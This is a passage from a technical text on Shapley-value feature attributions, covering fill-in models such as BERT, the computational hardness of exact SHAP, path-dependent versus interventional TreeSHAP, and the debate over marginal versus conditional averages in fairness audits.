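The average over these 43 draws is 0.55, so "forced" gets a score of about 0.45 if the original sentence has a probability close to 1. A reviewer could have opened with "warm" or "wonderful" instead, and the classifier would have labeled the review positive despite "condescending". Deletion misses this because it removes the word without substituting another.

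Averaging over likely replacements can lower the score of an unimportant token. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", Kim and colleagues replaced the second comma with a padding token, a filler the classifier treats as a blank. The probability of "positive" fell from 0.979 to 0.890, which gives the comma a weight of evidence of 2.5. BERT assigns "a" a probability of 0.009 in that position and "not" 0.002, and the classifier's outputs with these words are 0.977 and 0.457. If the remaining probability falls on the comma itself and other tokens that barely change the output, the average output is 0.978 and the comma's score falls to 0.07.

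BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so averaging over all of them takes 30,522 classifier runs for each position. Kim and colleagues kept only words with a probability above 0.00001. This left 791 words on average, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. With two words missing, there would still be about 626,000 possible pairs. When more words are missing, software could sample a word for one position, insert it, and then use BERT to predict the next. Harbecke and Alt warn that the language model's errors could grow as more words are removed.

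The scores also depend on which language model fills the gaps. Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews and left the classifier unchanged. The score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, presumably because the adapted BERT predicted these words better.

### When the fill-in model restores the evidence

A good fill-in model often puts back what the analyst removed. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) gives the phrase "hot air balloons" as an example. When one word is hidden at a time, BERT predicts "hot" with probability 0.9997, "air" with 0.988 and "balloons" with 0.963, so all three words get attribution scores close to zero.

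This follows from the formula. Let q be the probability of the original word, and m the average output over all other words. Then

f(x) − ( q f(x) + (1 − q) m ) = (1 − q)( f(x) − m )

Since the outputs are probabilities, the difference cannot exceed 1 − q, so for "hot" it is at most 0.0003 for any classifier. Pham and colleagues randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer three times, and the scores for these words stayed near zero. Such words are common. In three data sets, BERT guessed the hidden word correctly about 49%, 60% and 65% of the time.

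Inpainting has the same effect. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the class probability from 0.83 to 0.39. When an inpainter filled that area instead, it completed the car, so the probability fell less.

Leaving the original word out of the average doesn't solve the problem. The remaining candidates for "hot" have a combined probability of 0.0003, so the classifier would again receive implausible sentences.

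Zintgraf and colleagues had already described the effect and considered it desirable. With conditional sampling, a pixel gets a high score only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. Harbecke and Alt similarly interpret their score as the information a word adds. Someone who has read "air balloons" learns almost nothing from "hot", so a score near zero is correct under that interpretation. But the score doesn't show whether the classifier reacts to "hot". To find out, an analyst has to replace the word with something unlikely.

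Removing only one word at a time makes the problem worse, as in the "1 OR 1" example. Suppose a classifier returns 1 for a sentence with "hot air balloons" and averages 0.1 when all three words are missing. Suppose also that BERT can restore any two of the words from the third. Each word then scores 0 when removed alone. Conditional Shapley values avoid these zeros by dividing the increase of 0.9 equally among the words, but each word gets 0.3 even if the classifier uses only one of them.

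Experiments cannot easily settle which scores are better, because many tests favour one side. A common test removes the highest-scoring words and checks how fast the class probability falls. Pham and colleagues ran it on film reviews in two versions:

| How the test removes words | Scores from deletion | Scores from BERT replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Replaces them using BERT | 0.507 | 0.492 |

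(Lower is better.)

Each method does best on the version of the test that removes words the same way it does. Kim and colleagues had used the BERT version to show that their method was better than padding tokens. Agarwal and Nguyen's results for images are more convincing, because the inpainting methods did better even though the test removed pixels by setting them to zero.

Pham and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring words from the training data, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy. Using BERT to replace words did no better than deleting them. Deleting one word lowered a classifier's accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so BERT had little room to improve on deletion. LIME deletes about half the words, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling those gaps with BERT improved LIME slightly but consistently in the retraining tests, although its scores did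 not agree better with the words that people had marked as important. Realistic replacements therefore seem most useful when many words are missing, as in most subsets for Shapley values.

### Methods in 2025 and 2026

Despite this work, recent image methods often still use simple fills. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) replaces removed pixels with a fixed baseline, and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) uses baselines such as zeros or the data set average. *Tracing the Evidence*, a 2026 paper on models that take both images and text, tests its explanations by blurring image regions and replacing words in the question with padding tokens.

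As generators have improved, researchers have begun using inpainting to test explanations. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to fill the patches that an explanation scores highest. It replaces at most 50% of an image because, beyond that, the generator often adds another object, which changes the prediction whether or not the explanation was right.

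For large language models, the main obstacle is input length. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) cites the huge number of possible subsets and the computation each run needs. Many methods therefore score sentences or longer segments instead of tokens, the words and word fragments these models process.

Methods for removing text vary. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares several, including one that overwrites sentences with end-of-sequence tokens and ReAGent, which inserts words predicted by a model related to BERT. *DMDIntel* (2026) tests its scores by replacing tokens with whitespace. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text intact and blocks the model's attention to the chosen tokens. This keeps the remaining tokens in place, but a model trained on complete text may not handle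 such gaps well.

A language model can also supply the conditional distribution itself. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by how much it raises the probability of the model's response:

A = log [ P(response | prompt) / Σ_w P(response | prompt with w) B(w) ]

Here w runs over the whole vocabulary and B(w) is the probability of w given the rest of the prompt. Most large language models predict only the next token, so they don't report B(w) directly. Bayes' rule gives it from probabilities that they do report:

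B(w) ∝ P(w | earlier tokens) × P(later tokens | earlier tokens, w)

No separate fill-in model is needed, but each position takes one run per vocabulary entry. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. Tokens that scored near zero were mostly ones the model could guess from the rest of the prompt, as in "hot air balloons". In two older models, some tokens that scored near zero were hard to guess. Shilpika and colleagues interpret these scores as noise and as a sign that the two models had not learned the distribution of their training text well.

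## Decision trees and the limits of exact computation

Most of the methods so far compensate for not knowing the joint distribution of the features. Even if the analyst knew it exactly, the Shapley formula would still sum over 2^M subsets, so an exact answer with many features requires a faster way to compute the sum. Whether one exists depends on the model, the distribution and the choice between the marginal and the conditional average.

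An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as M³, rather than exponentially like 2^M. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any such problem. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard or #P-hard problem, and most researchers doubt one exists.

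### When the features are independent

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved that, for independent features, Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time if and only if the model's average output can.

Half of the proof is short. The Shapley values sum to f(x) minus the average output, so anyone who has them can work out the average output. The other half has to recover the Shapley values from average outputs alone. For binary features, it works like this. With probability q, set a feature to its known value, and otherwise draw it from its usual distribution. Do this separately for every feature. The result is another distribution with independent features, so we can compute the model's average output under it, A(q). But A(q) is also the average of v(S) over random subsets that include each feature with probability q:

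A(q) = Σ_k q^k (1 − q)^(M−k) V_k

Here V_k is the sum of v(S) over all subsets with k features. Computing A(q) for M + 1 different values of q gives M + 1 linear equations, which is enough to solve for V_0 to V_M.

For example, let f return 1 when two independent coin flips both equal 1, and let x = (1, 1). Each feature then equals 1 with probability (1 + q)/2, so A(q) = ((1 + q)/2)². For q = 0, 1/2 and 1, this gives 1/4, 9/16 and 1. The solution is V_0 = 1/4, V_1 = 1 and V_2 = 1. This is correct, because v = 1/2 when either feature alone is known, and V_1 is the sum of those two values.

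To score feature j, the analyst applies this procedure to the other M − 1 features twice, once with feature j fixed at its known value and once with it drawn at random. With 20 features, the analyst computes 40 average outputs per feature, or 800 in total, instead of v(S) for all 1,048,576 subsets.

The average output of a decision tree is easy to compute because each input ends up in exactly one leaf. The average is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. If the features are independent, that probability is a product of one probability per feature. A random forest or boosted ensemble adds up many trees, so its average output is the sum of the trees' average outputs. For linear regression, the average output is the output at the mean input.

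Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the average output of a logistic regression model is #P-hard to compute, even though the model is simple and even if every feature is a fair coin flip. Their proof uses the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the list 1, 2 and 3, the model has three binary features, whose coefficients are these numbers multiplied by a huge constant. The intercept is set so that the output is almost exactly 1 when the numbers whose features equal 1 add up to more than 3, and almost exactly 0 otherwise. Of the eight possible selections, three have a sum above 3, three have a sum below 3, and two have a sum of exactly 3, so the average output is almost exactly 3/8. It would have been 1/2 if no selection had split the list evenly. The number of even splits can therefore be calculated from the shortfall, and counting even splits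 is #P-hard.

Neural networks with logistic units include logistic regression as a special case, so computing their Shapley values exactly is at least as hard. This hardness result applies to a model that outputs probabilities. On the log-odds scale, however, logistic regression is linear, so each Shapley value takes one multiplication when features are independent.

### When the features depend on each other

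When features are dependent, even the simplest models can be hard to explain. Van den Broeck and colleagues considered a model that just returns feature 0, under a naive Bayes distribution, in which features 1 to n are independent of each other once feature 0 is known. Feature 0 could be a disease and the others its symptoms.

The marginal Shapley values are trivial to compute. Feature 0's Shapley value is the difference between its value and its mean, and every symptom's is zero. Under the conditional average, v(S) for a set of symptoms is the probability of the disease given those symptoms. Each known symptom adds a fixed amount to the log odds of the disease, so this probability is a logistic regression on the set of known symptoms. Any single v(S) is easy to compute, but the Shapley formula sums over all the sets, and the problem of dividing numbers into equal groups appears again. Van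 den Broeck and colleagues proved that deciding whether feature 0's score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard.

The last case is the empirical distribution, which gives every row of a data set the same probability. Computing v(S) for one subset takes a single pass through the rows, but computing the conditional Shapley values is #P-hard, again even for models that return a single feature.

Marzouk and colleagues compared the different value functions for the same models. One of their distributions is the hidden Markov model, which puts the features in a sequence and lets each one depend on an unobserved state that changes from one position to the next. It includes independent features and empirical distributions as special cases. For a single decision tree, the results are:

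| Value function | Independent features | Empirical distribution | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Marginal average | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Conditional average | Polynomial | Hard | Hard |

("Hard" means NP-hard or #P-hard.)

The same table applies to linear regression and to ensembles that add up their trees' outputs. The marginal average would therefore keep a computational advantage even if the analyst knew the conditional distributions perfectly and didn't have to estimate them.

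The conditional average can be tractable even when features are dependent. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees when each feature depends directly only on the one before it. In such a chain, a removed feature depends only on the nearest known feature on either side, so an algorithm can work along the chain without listing the subsets. This no longer holds when there is a hidden state, because every known feature provides some evidence about that state, as every symptom does about the disease.

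The difficulty of exact computation also depends on how an ensemble combines its trees. Marzouk and colleagues proved that even the baseline version is NP-hard when the trees vote and the model returns only the winning class. Their proof encodes a logical puzzle with m conditions as m trees, one per condition, and adds m − 1 trees that always vote no. A majority then votes yes only if all m conditions hold, so computing one Shapley value reveals whether the puzzle has a solution. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) adds that Shapley values for tree ensembles take polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed. But the exponent can grow with the number of trees, so this helps little when there are hundreds. Analysts can usually avoid the problem by explaining the summed score or the average vote instead of the winning class.

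### What worst-case results leave open

These results show that no known algorithm is both exact and fast for every model and distribution of a given type. Exact explanations may still be quick to compute for a particular model, such as one bank's credit model.

Exact averaging for logistic regression is hard only when the coefficients have an enormous number of different sums. If a model has 50 independent binary features, with coefficients between −5 and 5 rounded to two decimals, the sum of the active coefficients can take at most 50,001 different values. A computer can calculate the probability of each sum by adding one feature at a time, which takes a few million steps, and then average the outputs exactly.

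The proofs also require more precision than an explanation does. With 50 numbers to divide, one additional way of splitting them evenly changes the average output by about 10^−15, and an applicant doesn't need scores that precise. If a model returns probabilities, 18,500 random inputs are enough to estimate its average output to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. Shapley values are averages over random orders of the features, so they can similarly be estimated by sampling orders if the analyst can compute v(S) or draw from the conditional distribution. Both are easy for naive Bayes and hidden Markov models, although their exact Shapley values are hard to compute. Marzouk and colleagues leave a systematic study of approximation to future work.

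Conversely, the results of a fast exact algorithm are only as good as the distribution it uses. With continuous features, the exact conditional Shapley values for the empirical distribution can be the same for every feature, as in the earlier example of a row that shares no value with any other row.

### How path-dependent TreeSHAP works

Trees have a special advantage even when features depend on each other. The output is constant within a leaf, so the conditional average needs only one probability per leaf:

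v(S) = Σ over leaves of (leaf value) × P(X reaches the leaf | X_S = x_S)

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, proposed estimating these probabilities from counts that tree software already stores, namely how many training rows passed through each node. For a given subset S, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Start at the root of the tree.
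2. If the node splits on a known feature, follow the branch that x takes.
3. If the node splits on a removed feature, follow both branches, and weight each by the share of the node's training rows that went that way.
4. Multiply each leaf's value by the weights along the path to it, and add up the results.

This method is now known as path-dependent TreeSHAP. It needs no background data and never runs the model on a mixed input. Running it separately for every subset of M features would take on the order of TL2^M steps for T trees with up to L leaves each. Lundberg and colleagues reduced this to TLD², where D is the depth of the trees, by tracking all subsets down the tree at once and recording only how many features they contain. Their software explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

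They presented the result as an estimate of the conditional average. The estimate is correct if the features are independent, but not in general.

### Why the order of the splits matters

Take the two binary features from the start, which agree in 80% of cases, and the model that returns 1 only if both are 1. The input is now (1, 1). Suppose the tree splits first on feature 1, then on feature 2 among the rows with x_1 = 1.

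If only feature 1 is known, the calculation follows the branch for x_1 = 1. There, 80% of the training rows have x_2 = 1, so v({1}) = 0.8, which is the conditional average. If only feature 2 is known, the calculation averages at the root, where half the rows go each way. The branch for x_1 = 0 gives 0 and the other gives 1, so v({2}) = 0.5, which is the marginal average. The root's counts don't reflect that x_2 = 1 makes x_1 = 1 more likely.

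The other two values are v(∅) = 0.4 and v({1,2}) = 1 in every version, which leads to these scores:

| Version | v({1}) | v({2}) | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional average | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Marginal average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Path-dependent, feature 1 split first | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, feature 2 split first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The two features play identical roles in both the model and the data, and the conditional and marginal averages give them equal scores. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives one feature three times the score of the other. Swapping the order of the splits also swaps the scores, although both trees return the same output for every input. More training data would not fix this, since the calculation already uses the exact probabilities.

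The feature at the root doesn't always get the larger score. For the input (1, 0), the tree that splits on feature 1 first gives 0.20 and −0.60, which exactly match the conditional Shapley values from the first worked example. The reversed tree gives 0.05 and −0.45, the same as the marginal Shapley values. A single tree can therefore match the conditional values for one applicant and neither the conditional nor the marginal values for another.

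Van den Broeck and colleagues used a similar example with six rows of data to show that the algorithm doesn't compute the conditional average. They also argue that no repair can make it a fast, exact algorithm for the original problem, because a tree can store any data set in its leaves, and computing exact Shapley values under the empirical distribution is #P-hard. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that path-dependent scores need not converge to the marginal Shapley values either, even with unlimited data.

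Although training produces only one tree, the scores for an equivalent tree can matter, because a small change in the data could lead the training algorithm to choose that tree instead. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two trees that compute the same function and whose first splits are almost equally good by the usual training criteria. For the 27% of inputs in one region, the features receive scores of about −0.49 and −0.25 under one tree and −0.29 and −0.45 under the other, so which feature appears to have mattered more depends on the tree.

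In an ensemble, such differences can partly cancel out. Averaging the two trees in the table would give each feature 0.30. But an ensemble may not contain both orders equally often, and a strong predictor probably appears near the root of many trees. In the skewed ten-feature simulation by Aas and colleagues, TreeSHAP's MAE was 1.181, barely better than the marginal average's 1.182.

TreeSHAP was a response to a problem with an earlier method by Saabas, which follows only the path that x takes and credits each split with the change in the average output. Lundberg and colleagues showed that a feature's Saabas score can fall when the model is changed to rely more on that feature. They also asked 34 people to divide the credit in a model that, like this one, requires two conditions, and the most common answer was to divide it equally. TreeSHAP also divides it equally in their example, where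 the two features are independent. In the dependent example above, the Saabas scores are 0.40 and 0.20, which are closer to equal than TreeSHAP's 0.45 and 0.15.

### The product behind the speed

The same simplification makes path-dependent TreeSHAP both fast and inaccurate. Each leaf's contribution to v(S) starts as the leaf's value times the share of training rows that reach it. Each known feature on the path then multiplies this contribution by a fixed factor. The factor is 0 if x fails any of the feature's splits, and otherwise 1 divided by the product of the shares of rows that passed each of those splits.

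In the tree that splits on feature 1 first, only one leaf has a nonzero value. Its starting number is 0.4. The factors are 1/0.5 = 2 for feature 1 and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for feature 2. This gives v({1}) = 0.8, v({2}) = 0.5 and v({1,2}) = 0.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 1, as before.

For the conditional average, no such factors exist. Each feature alone doubles the value from 0.4 to 0.8, so one fixed factor per feature would give 1.6 for both together instead of 1. The second feature adds less because the first has already made it likely. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls the hidden independence assumption the "path dependency problem", and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) describes it as a Markov property along the tree's path.

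The product makes the sum over subsets easy. Imagine that each feature becomes known at a random time between 0 and 1, which produces all orders equally often. At time p, every other feature is already known with probability p, so on average it contributes a factor of 1 − p plus p times its own factor. For feature 1 in the example, this gives

φ_1 = ∫ 0.4 × (2 − 1) × (1 − p + 1.25p) dp = 0.4 × 1.125 = 0.45

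with p running from 0 to 1. For feature 2, the integral is 0.4 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.15.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, compute these integrals by evaluating the product at eight fixed values of p. This is exact if no path contains more than 16 different features, and in their tests it was also accurate to the limits of the computer's number format on deeper trees. On a CPU, it was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as the original algorithm. They have added it to XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees. The scores are the same as the original algorithm's, so they still depend on the order of the splits.

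### The version that uses background data

A second algorithm, interventional TreeSHAP, computes the marginal average over a set of background rows. Its scores depend only on the model's outputs, so two trees that compute the same function get the same explanation. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives the first complete proof that the algorithm works.

It can avoid listing subsets because a leaf is simple to analyse when there is only one background row b. For each feature on the path to the leaf, there are four possibilities. If both x and b pass the feature's splits, it makes no difference whether the feature is known. If neither passes, no mixture of the two rows can reach the leaf. Otherwise, either only x passes or only b does. A mixed row reaches the leaf exactly when S contains all the features where only x passes and none of those where only b passes. If there are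 a features of the first kind and c of the second, the leaf's value times

(a − 1)! c! / (a + c)!

goes to each feature where only x passes. This fraction is the share of orders in which that feature completes the first group before any member of the second appears. Each feature where only b passes gets a negative score, with a! (c − 1)! in place of (a − 1)! c!.

In the example with x = (1, 1), the background row (0, 0) has a = 2 and c = 0 for the leaf with value 1, so each feature gets 1/2. The row (0, 1) gives feature 1 the full value of 1, the row (1, 0) gives feature 2 the full value, and the row (1, 1) gives both features zero. Weighting the rows by their probabilities gives each feature 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.30, regardless of which feature the tree splits on first.

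However, the running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000. If the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error in v(S) is up to about 0.03 with 100 rows (three percentage points in the credit example) and about 0.01 with 1,000. Liu and colleagues report that the library's estimates use at most 100 rows, so supplying more may not help.

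Newer algorithms avoid most of this computation. FastPD, by Liu and colleagues, goes through the background data once and stores, for every leaf and every set of removed features, the share of rows that pass the splits on those features. Explaining a prediction then mostly requires looking up these shares. For 10,000 predictions, 10,000 background rows and a tree with six levels and six different features, their formulas imply about 470 times fewer steps than interventional TreeSHAP, ignoring constant factors. The advantage shrinks quickly as trees use more features, because the number of stored sets grows exponentially.

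In CatBoost's trees, all the splits on one level use the same feature and threshold, so the leaves cover every combination of split outcomes. The stored leaf counts therefore give the joint distribution of those outcomes. Filom and colleagues use these counts to precompute the marginal Shapley values for each leaf from the whole training set, without background rows.

### Which version the software runs

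SHAP's tree explainer offers both versions. Since version 0.47, the default has been "auto", which uses the background-data version if the user supplies background rows and the path-dependent version otherwise. Older descriptions, including the one by Filom and colleagues, give the background-data version as the default. Two analysts could explain the same prediction with the same package and get (0.30, 0.30) and (0.45, 0.15), only because one of them supplied background rows.

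Path-dependent scores are probably more common. Wettenstein and colleagues describe them as the most widely used variant for tree ensembles. XGBoost's built-in explanations are path-dependent, and so is the default mode of shapiq, a package that also computes feature interactions. The scale of the scores can also determine the choice. For a two-class XGBoost classifier, SHAP explains the log odds by default and can explain the probability only with the background-data version. A bank that wants to tell applicants how many percentage points each feature added therefore has to supply background rows and will get marginal Shapley values.

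## Whether the marginal average is an approximation or the right target

Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP with background rows both compute marginal Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee derived these values as an approximation that is exact only when the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this derivation is wrong but the software computes the right quantity, because the marginal average is the correct target however strongly the features depend on each other. In their view, researchers such as Aas and colleagues, who replace it with better estimates of the conditional average, are estimating the wrong quantity. They say that a 2016 paper by Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick already contained all the ideas in their argument, at least implicitly.

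### The argument for the marginal average

The argument has three premises:

1. Someone who asks why a model returned f(x) wants to know how the output depends on the numbers that enter f.
2. Fixing some of those numbers and freeing the rest is an intervention on the program's input. It differs from learning something about the applicant.
3. Such an intervention leaves the free inputs at their usual joint distribution.

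The second premise uses a distinction from the study of causation. A clerk who learns that an applicant is 22 should expect a lower income. If the clerk instead types 22 into the age field of someone else's application, the income field doesn't change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the second case as do(X_1 = 22), where "do" means that someone sets the value from outside.

Janzing and colleagues therefore separate each real feature, such as the applicant's age, from the matching input, the number in the age field. Normally the real feature determines the input. An intervention overwrites the inputs in S and cuts their link to the real features, while the inputs in R still come from a real applicant. This gives

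E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The right-hand side is the marginal average, and the derivation doesn't assume that the features are independent. It also doesn't depend on whether age affects income in the real world, because the only causal fact it uses is that the inputs determine the output.

The third premise also requires drawing the removed features from whole background rows, because the intervention doesn't disturb the links among those features. Datta and colleagues instead drew each removed feature separately, which breaks those links as well.

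### A copied feature

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with the model f(x) = x_1, which does not use x_2. In their example, x_1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x_2 always equals x_1.

| Known features | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | x_1 | x_1 |
| 2 | x_1 | 1/2 |
| Both | x_1 | x_1 |

The two columns differ only when x_2 alone is known. Under the conditional average, x_2 reveals x_1 and therefore the output, so the Shapley value of feature 2 is

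φ_2 = ½(x_1 − ½) + ½(x_1 − x_1) = x_1/2 − 1/4

Under the conditional average, feature 2's attribution is 1/4 when x_1 = 1 and −1/4 when x_1 = 0. Under the marginal average, adding feature 2 changes nothing in either order, so its attribution is 0.

The conditional result is consistent with the rule that a feature with no effect gets a Shapley value of zero, because the rule is about effects on v, and x_2 changes the conditional v. Sundararajan and Najmi turned the rule into a requirement on f, called Dummy, that a feature f ignores must get zero. Of the two averages, only the marginal one meets this requirement.

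Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated normal data and on smartphone motion data. They defined the correct score of a feature as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Scores from the marginal average came closer to this than scores from the conditional average. But the definition is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiments show how far the two kinds of score differ and can't show which kind is right.

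Sundararajan and Najmi also objected that, under both averages, two features can get different scores even when the function treats them alike and their values are equal. Suppose f(x) = x_1 + x_2, the features are independent and each is 1 or 2, and the input is (2, 2). If x_1 is 2 in 90% of cases and x_2 is 2 in 50%, the scores are 0.1 and 0.5. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable because the rarer value contributes more to the gap between the output and its average.

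### The argument for the conditional average

The opposing argument starts from a different idea of what f(x) is:

1. The output f(x) is a prediction about an applicant, so v(S) should be the prediction for someone of whom only x_S is known.
2. Predictions from different sets of known features should fit together as probabilities.
3. Only completions that can occur should count, each in proportion to how often it occurs with the known values.

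Covert and colleagues show that the third premise follows from the first two. Suppose f(x) estimates the probability that an applicant with features x will default. By the rules of probability, the estimate for applicants with known values x_S must be the average of f over the possible values of x_R, weighted by p(x_R | x_S). The conditional average is therefore the only v consistent with both f and the data distribution. The same holds for a regression model that estimates an expected outcome.

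In the two-feature example from the start, where f returns 1 only if both features are 1, the marginal average fails this test. Its v({1}) is 0.5 when x_1 = 1 and 0 when x_1 = 0. Each case makes up half the population, so v({1}) averages 0.25, but the average output over the same population, v(∅), is 0.4. The conditional average gives values of 0.8 and 0, which do average to 0.4.

Janzing and colleagues could accept this calculation and keep their conclusion. For them, v(S) is the average output of a program over altered inputs, and such averages need not behave like probabilities about people. Covert and colleagues' theorem is correct, but it can't settle the dispute, because someone who wants to know how f uses its inputs would reject its first premise.

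Frye and colleagues add that two models with the same outputs on all real data should have the same explanation. The conditional average guarantees this, while the marginal average also depends on outputs for inputs that do not occur. They tested the consequences on 10,000 simulated points with 20 features. In a normal point, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A model called an isolation forest identified the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest scores to the first five features.

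The marginal average failed to do so for about a quarter of the outliers with very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional average failed far less often. When the marginal average combines features from a point with hidden value 1 and a point with hidden value 0, the mixture is itself an outlier, so the forest returns high outputs even for subsets that leave out the five unusual features.

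This is better evidence than the linear experiments, because the researchers knew from the simulation which features made a point unusual. Still, the test concerns what is unusual about a point in the data. The forest does return high outputs for the mixtures, which someone studying the forest itself might want to know.

If f is so accurate that f(x) equals the true probability of an outcome, the conditional average v(S) equals the true probability given x_S, so the scores reflect how well each feature predicts the outcome in the real world. Frye and colleagues checked this on the drug data by training a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. Scores based on the accuracy of these forests agreed with the conditional scores for the original forest.

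### Objections to crediting correlated features

Critics of the conditional average most often object that it credits features the model ignores. Kumar and colleagues call this the "indirect influence" debate. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly consider such credit paradoxical. Philip Adler and colleagues, who study indirect influence in models, defend it, arguing that a feature's information can enter a model through other features.

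Rozenfeld objects to the conditional average on causal grounds. Suppose feature 1 causes feature 2 in the two-feature example. A causal explanation would then reveal feature 1 first, which gives scores of 0.4 and −0.8 for the input (1, 0). If feature 2 causes feature 1, the order is reversed and the scores are 0 and −0.4. The conditional Shapley values, 0.20 and −0.60, are the averages of these two pairs of scores. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional average treats a correlation as causation in both directions at once, and calls it fundamentally unsound. He considers the marginal average's problems practical, because they come from sparse data or poor extrapolation, which analysts can at least partly fix.

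The calculation is right, but any Shapley value for two features averages over two orders. The conditional scores look absurd if each order is read as a claim about causes. If each order instead describes someone learning the features one at a time, the scores are not causal claims and the objection is no longer convincing.

Kumar and colleagues found a problem that doesn't depend on the causal reading. Add a third feature to the two-feature example that always equals feature 2. Nothing changes in the model's outputs or in what anyone can know about an applicant, yet the conditional scores change:

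| Features scored | φ_1 | φ_2 | φ_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.20 | −0.60 | – |
| 1, 2 and the copy | 0.13 | −0.27 | −0.27 |

Feature 2 loses more than half its score, and together with its copy it gets only −0.53. Feature 1's score changes too, although it wasn't copied. It now comes first in a third of the orders instead of half, because feature 2 and its copy count as two features even though they carry the same information. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore reach different numbers. An organisation could also make a sensitive feature look less important by adding copies of it.

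One remedy is to score the copies as a group, which restores 0.20 and −0.60. Grouping is easy for exact copies, but when features are only strongly correlated, the analyst has to decide how much correlation justifies a group.

Under the marginal average, an unused copy of feature 2 gets zero and the other scores stay at 0.05 and −0.45. But if the bank rewrites its model to read the copy instead of feature 2, the −0.45 moves to the copy, although every real applicant gets the same output as before. Conditional scores would not change after such a rewrite, but they can change when someone adds unused columns, which leaves marginal scores unaffected. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two a "catch-22".

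### Detecting a proxy for a sensitive attribute

Giving credit to features that a model doesn't use can be an advantage in an audit. Lenders have used an applicant's neighbourhood in place of race, a practice known as redlining. If a model uses only the neighbourhood, race has a marginal score of zero, however closely the two are linked. The conditional score for race is not zero, as long as race helps to predict the model's output.

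Frye and colleagues show how a developer could exploit this. If the other features determine an applicant's sex, the developer can replace sex in the model with a formula based on those features. The outputs for real people stay the same, but the marginal score for sex becomes zero. To test a similar change, they trained a network to predict income from the census data, then trained it further with a penalty for relying on sex. The new version made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. The average marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores remained similar.

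A conditional score above zero doesn't prove discrimination, however. If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.3 and the model returns x_1, feature 2 gets a score of 0.15x_2 even though the model doesn't use it. If x_1 legitimately measures ability to repay, a sensitive attribute could get the same score without any wrongdoing. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* also notes that an analyst can find proxies in simpler ways, such as checking correlations. A conditional score is a reason to investigate which features carry the information and whether the bank may use them.

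### Choosing by purpose

In the same paper, Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither average is right in general. They recommend the marginal average for staying "true to the model" and the conditional average for staying "true to the data".

Their first case is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by score, and replaced up to ten features with their means, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much more when they followed the marginal ranking.

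That outcome was close to guaranteed. Logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale, so the marginal score of a feature is exactly the change in log odds from setting it to its mean. This also makes the marginal average suitable here, because the applicant is asking about the bank's formula. Neither average is enough to tell the applicant what to do more broadly, because someone who takes a better-paid job may also move house and borrow more, which would also change the model's inputs.

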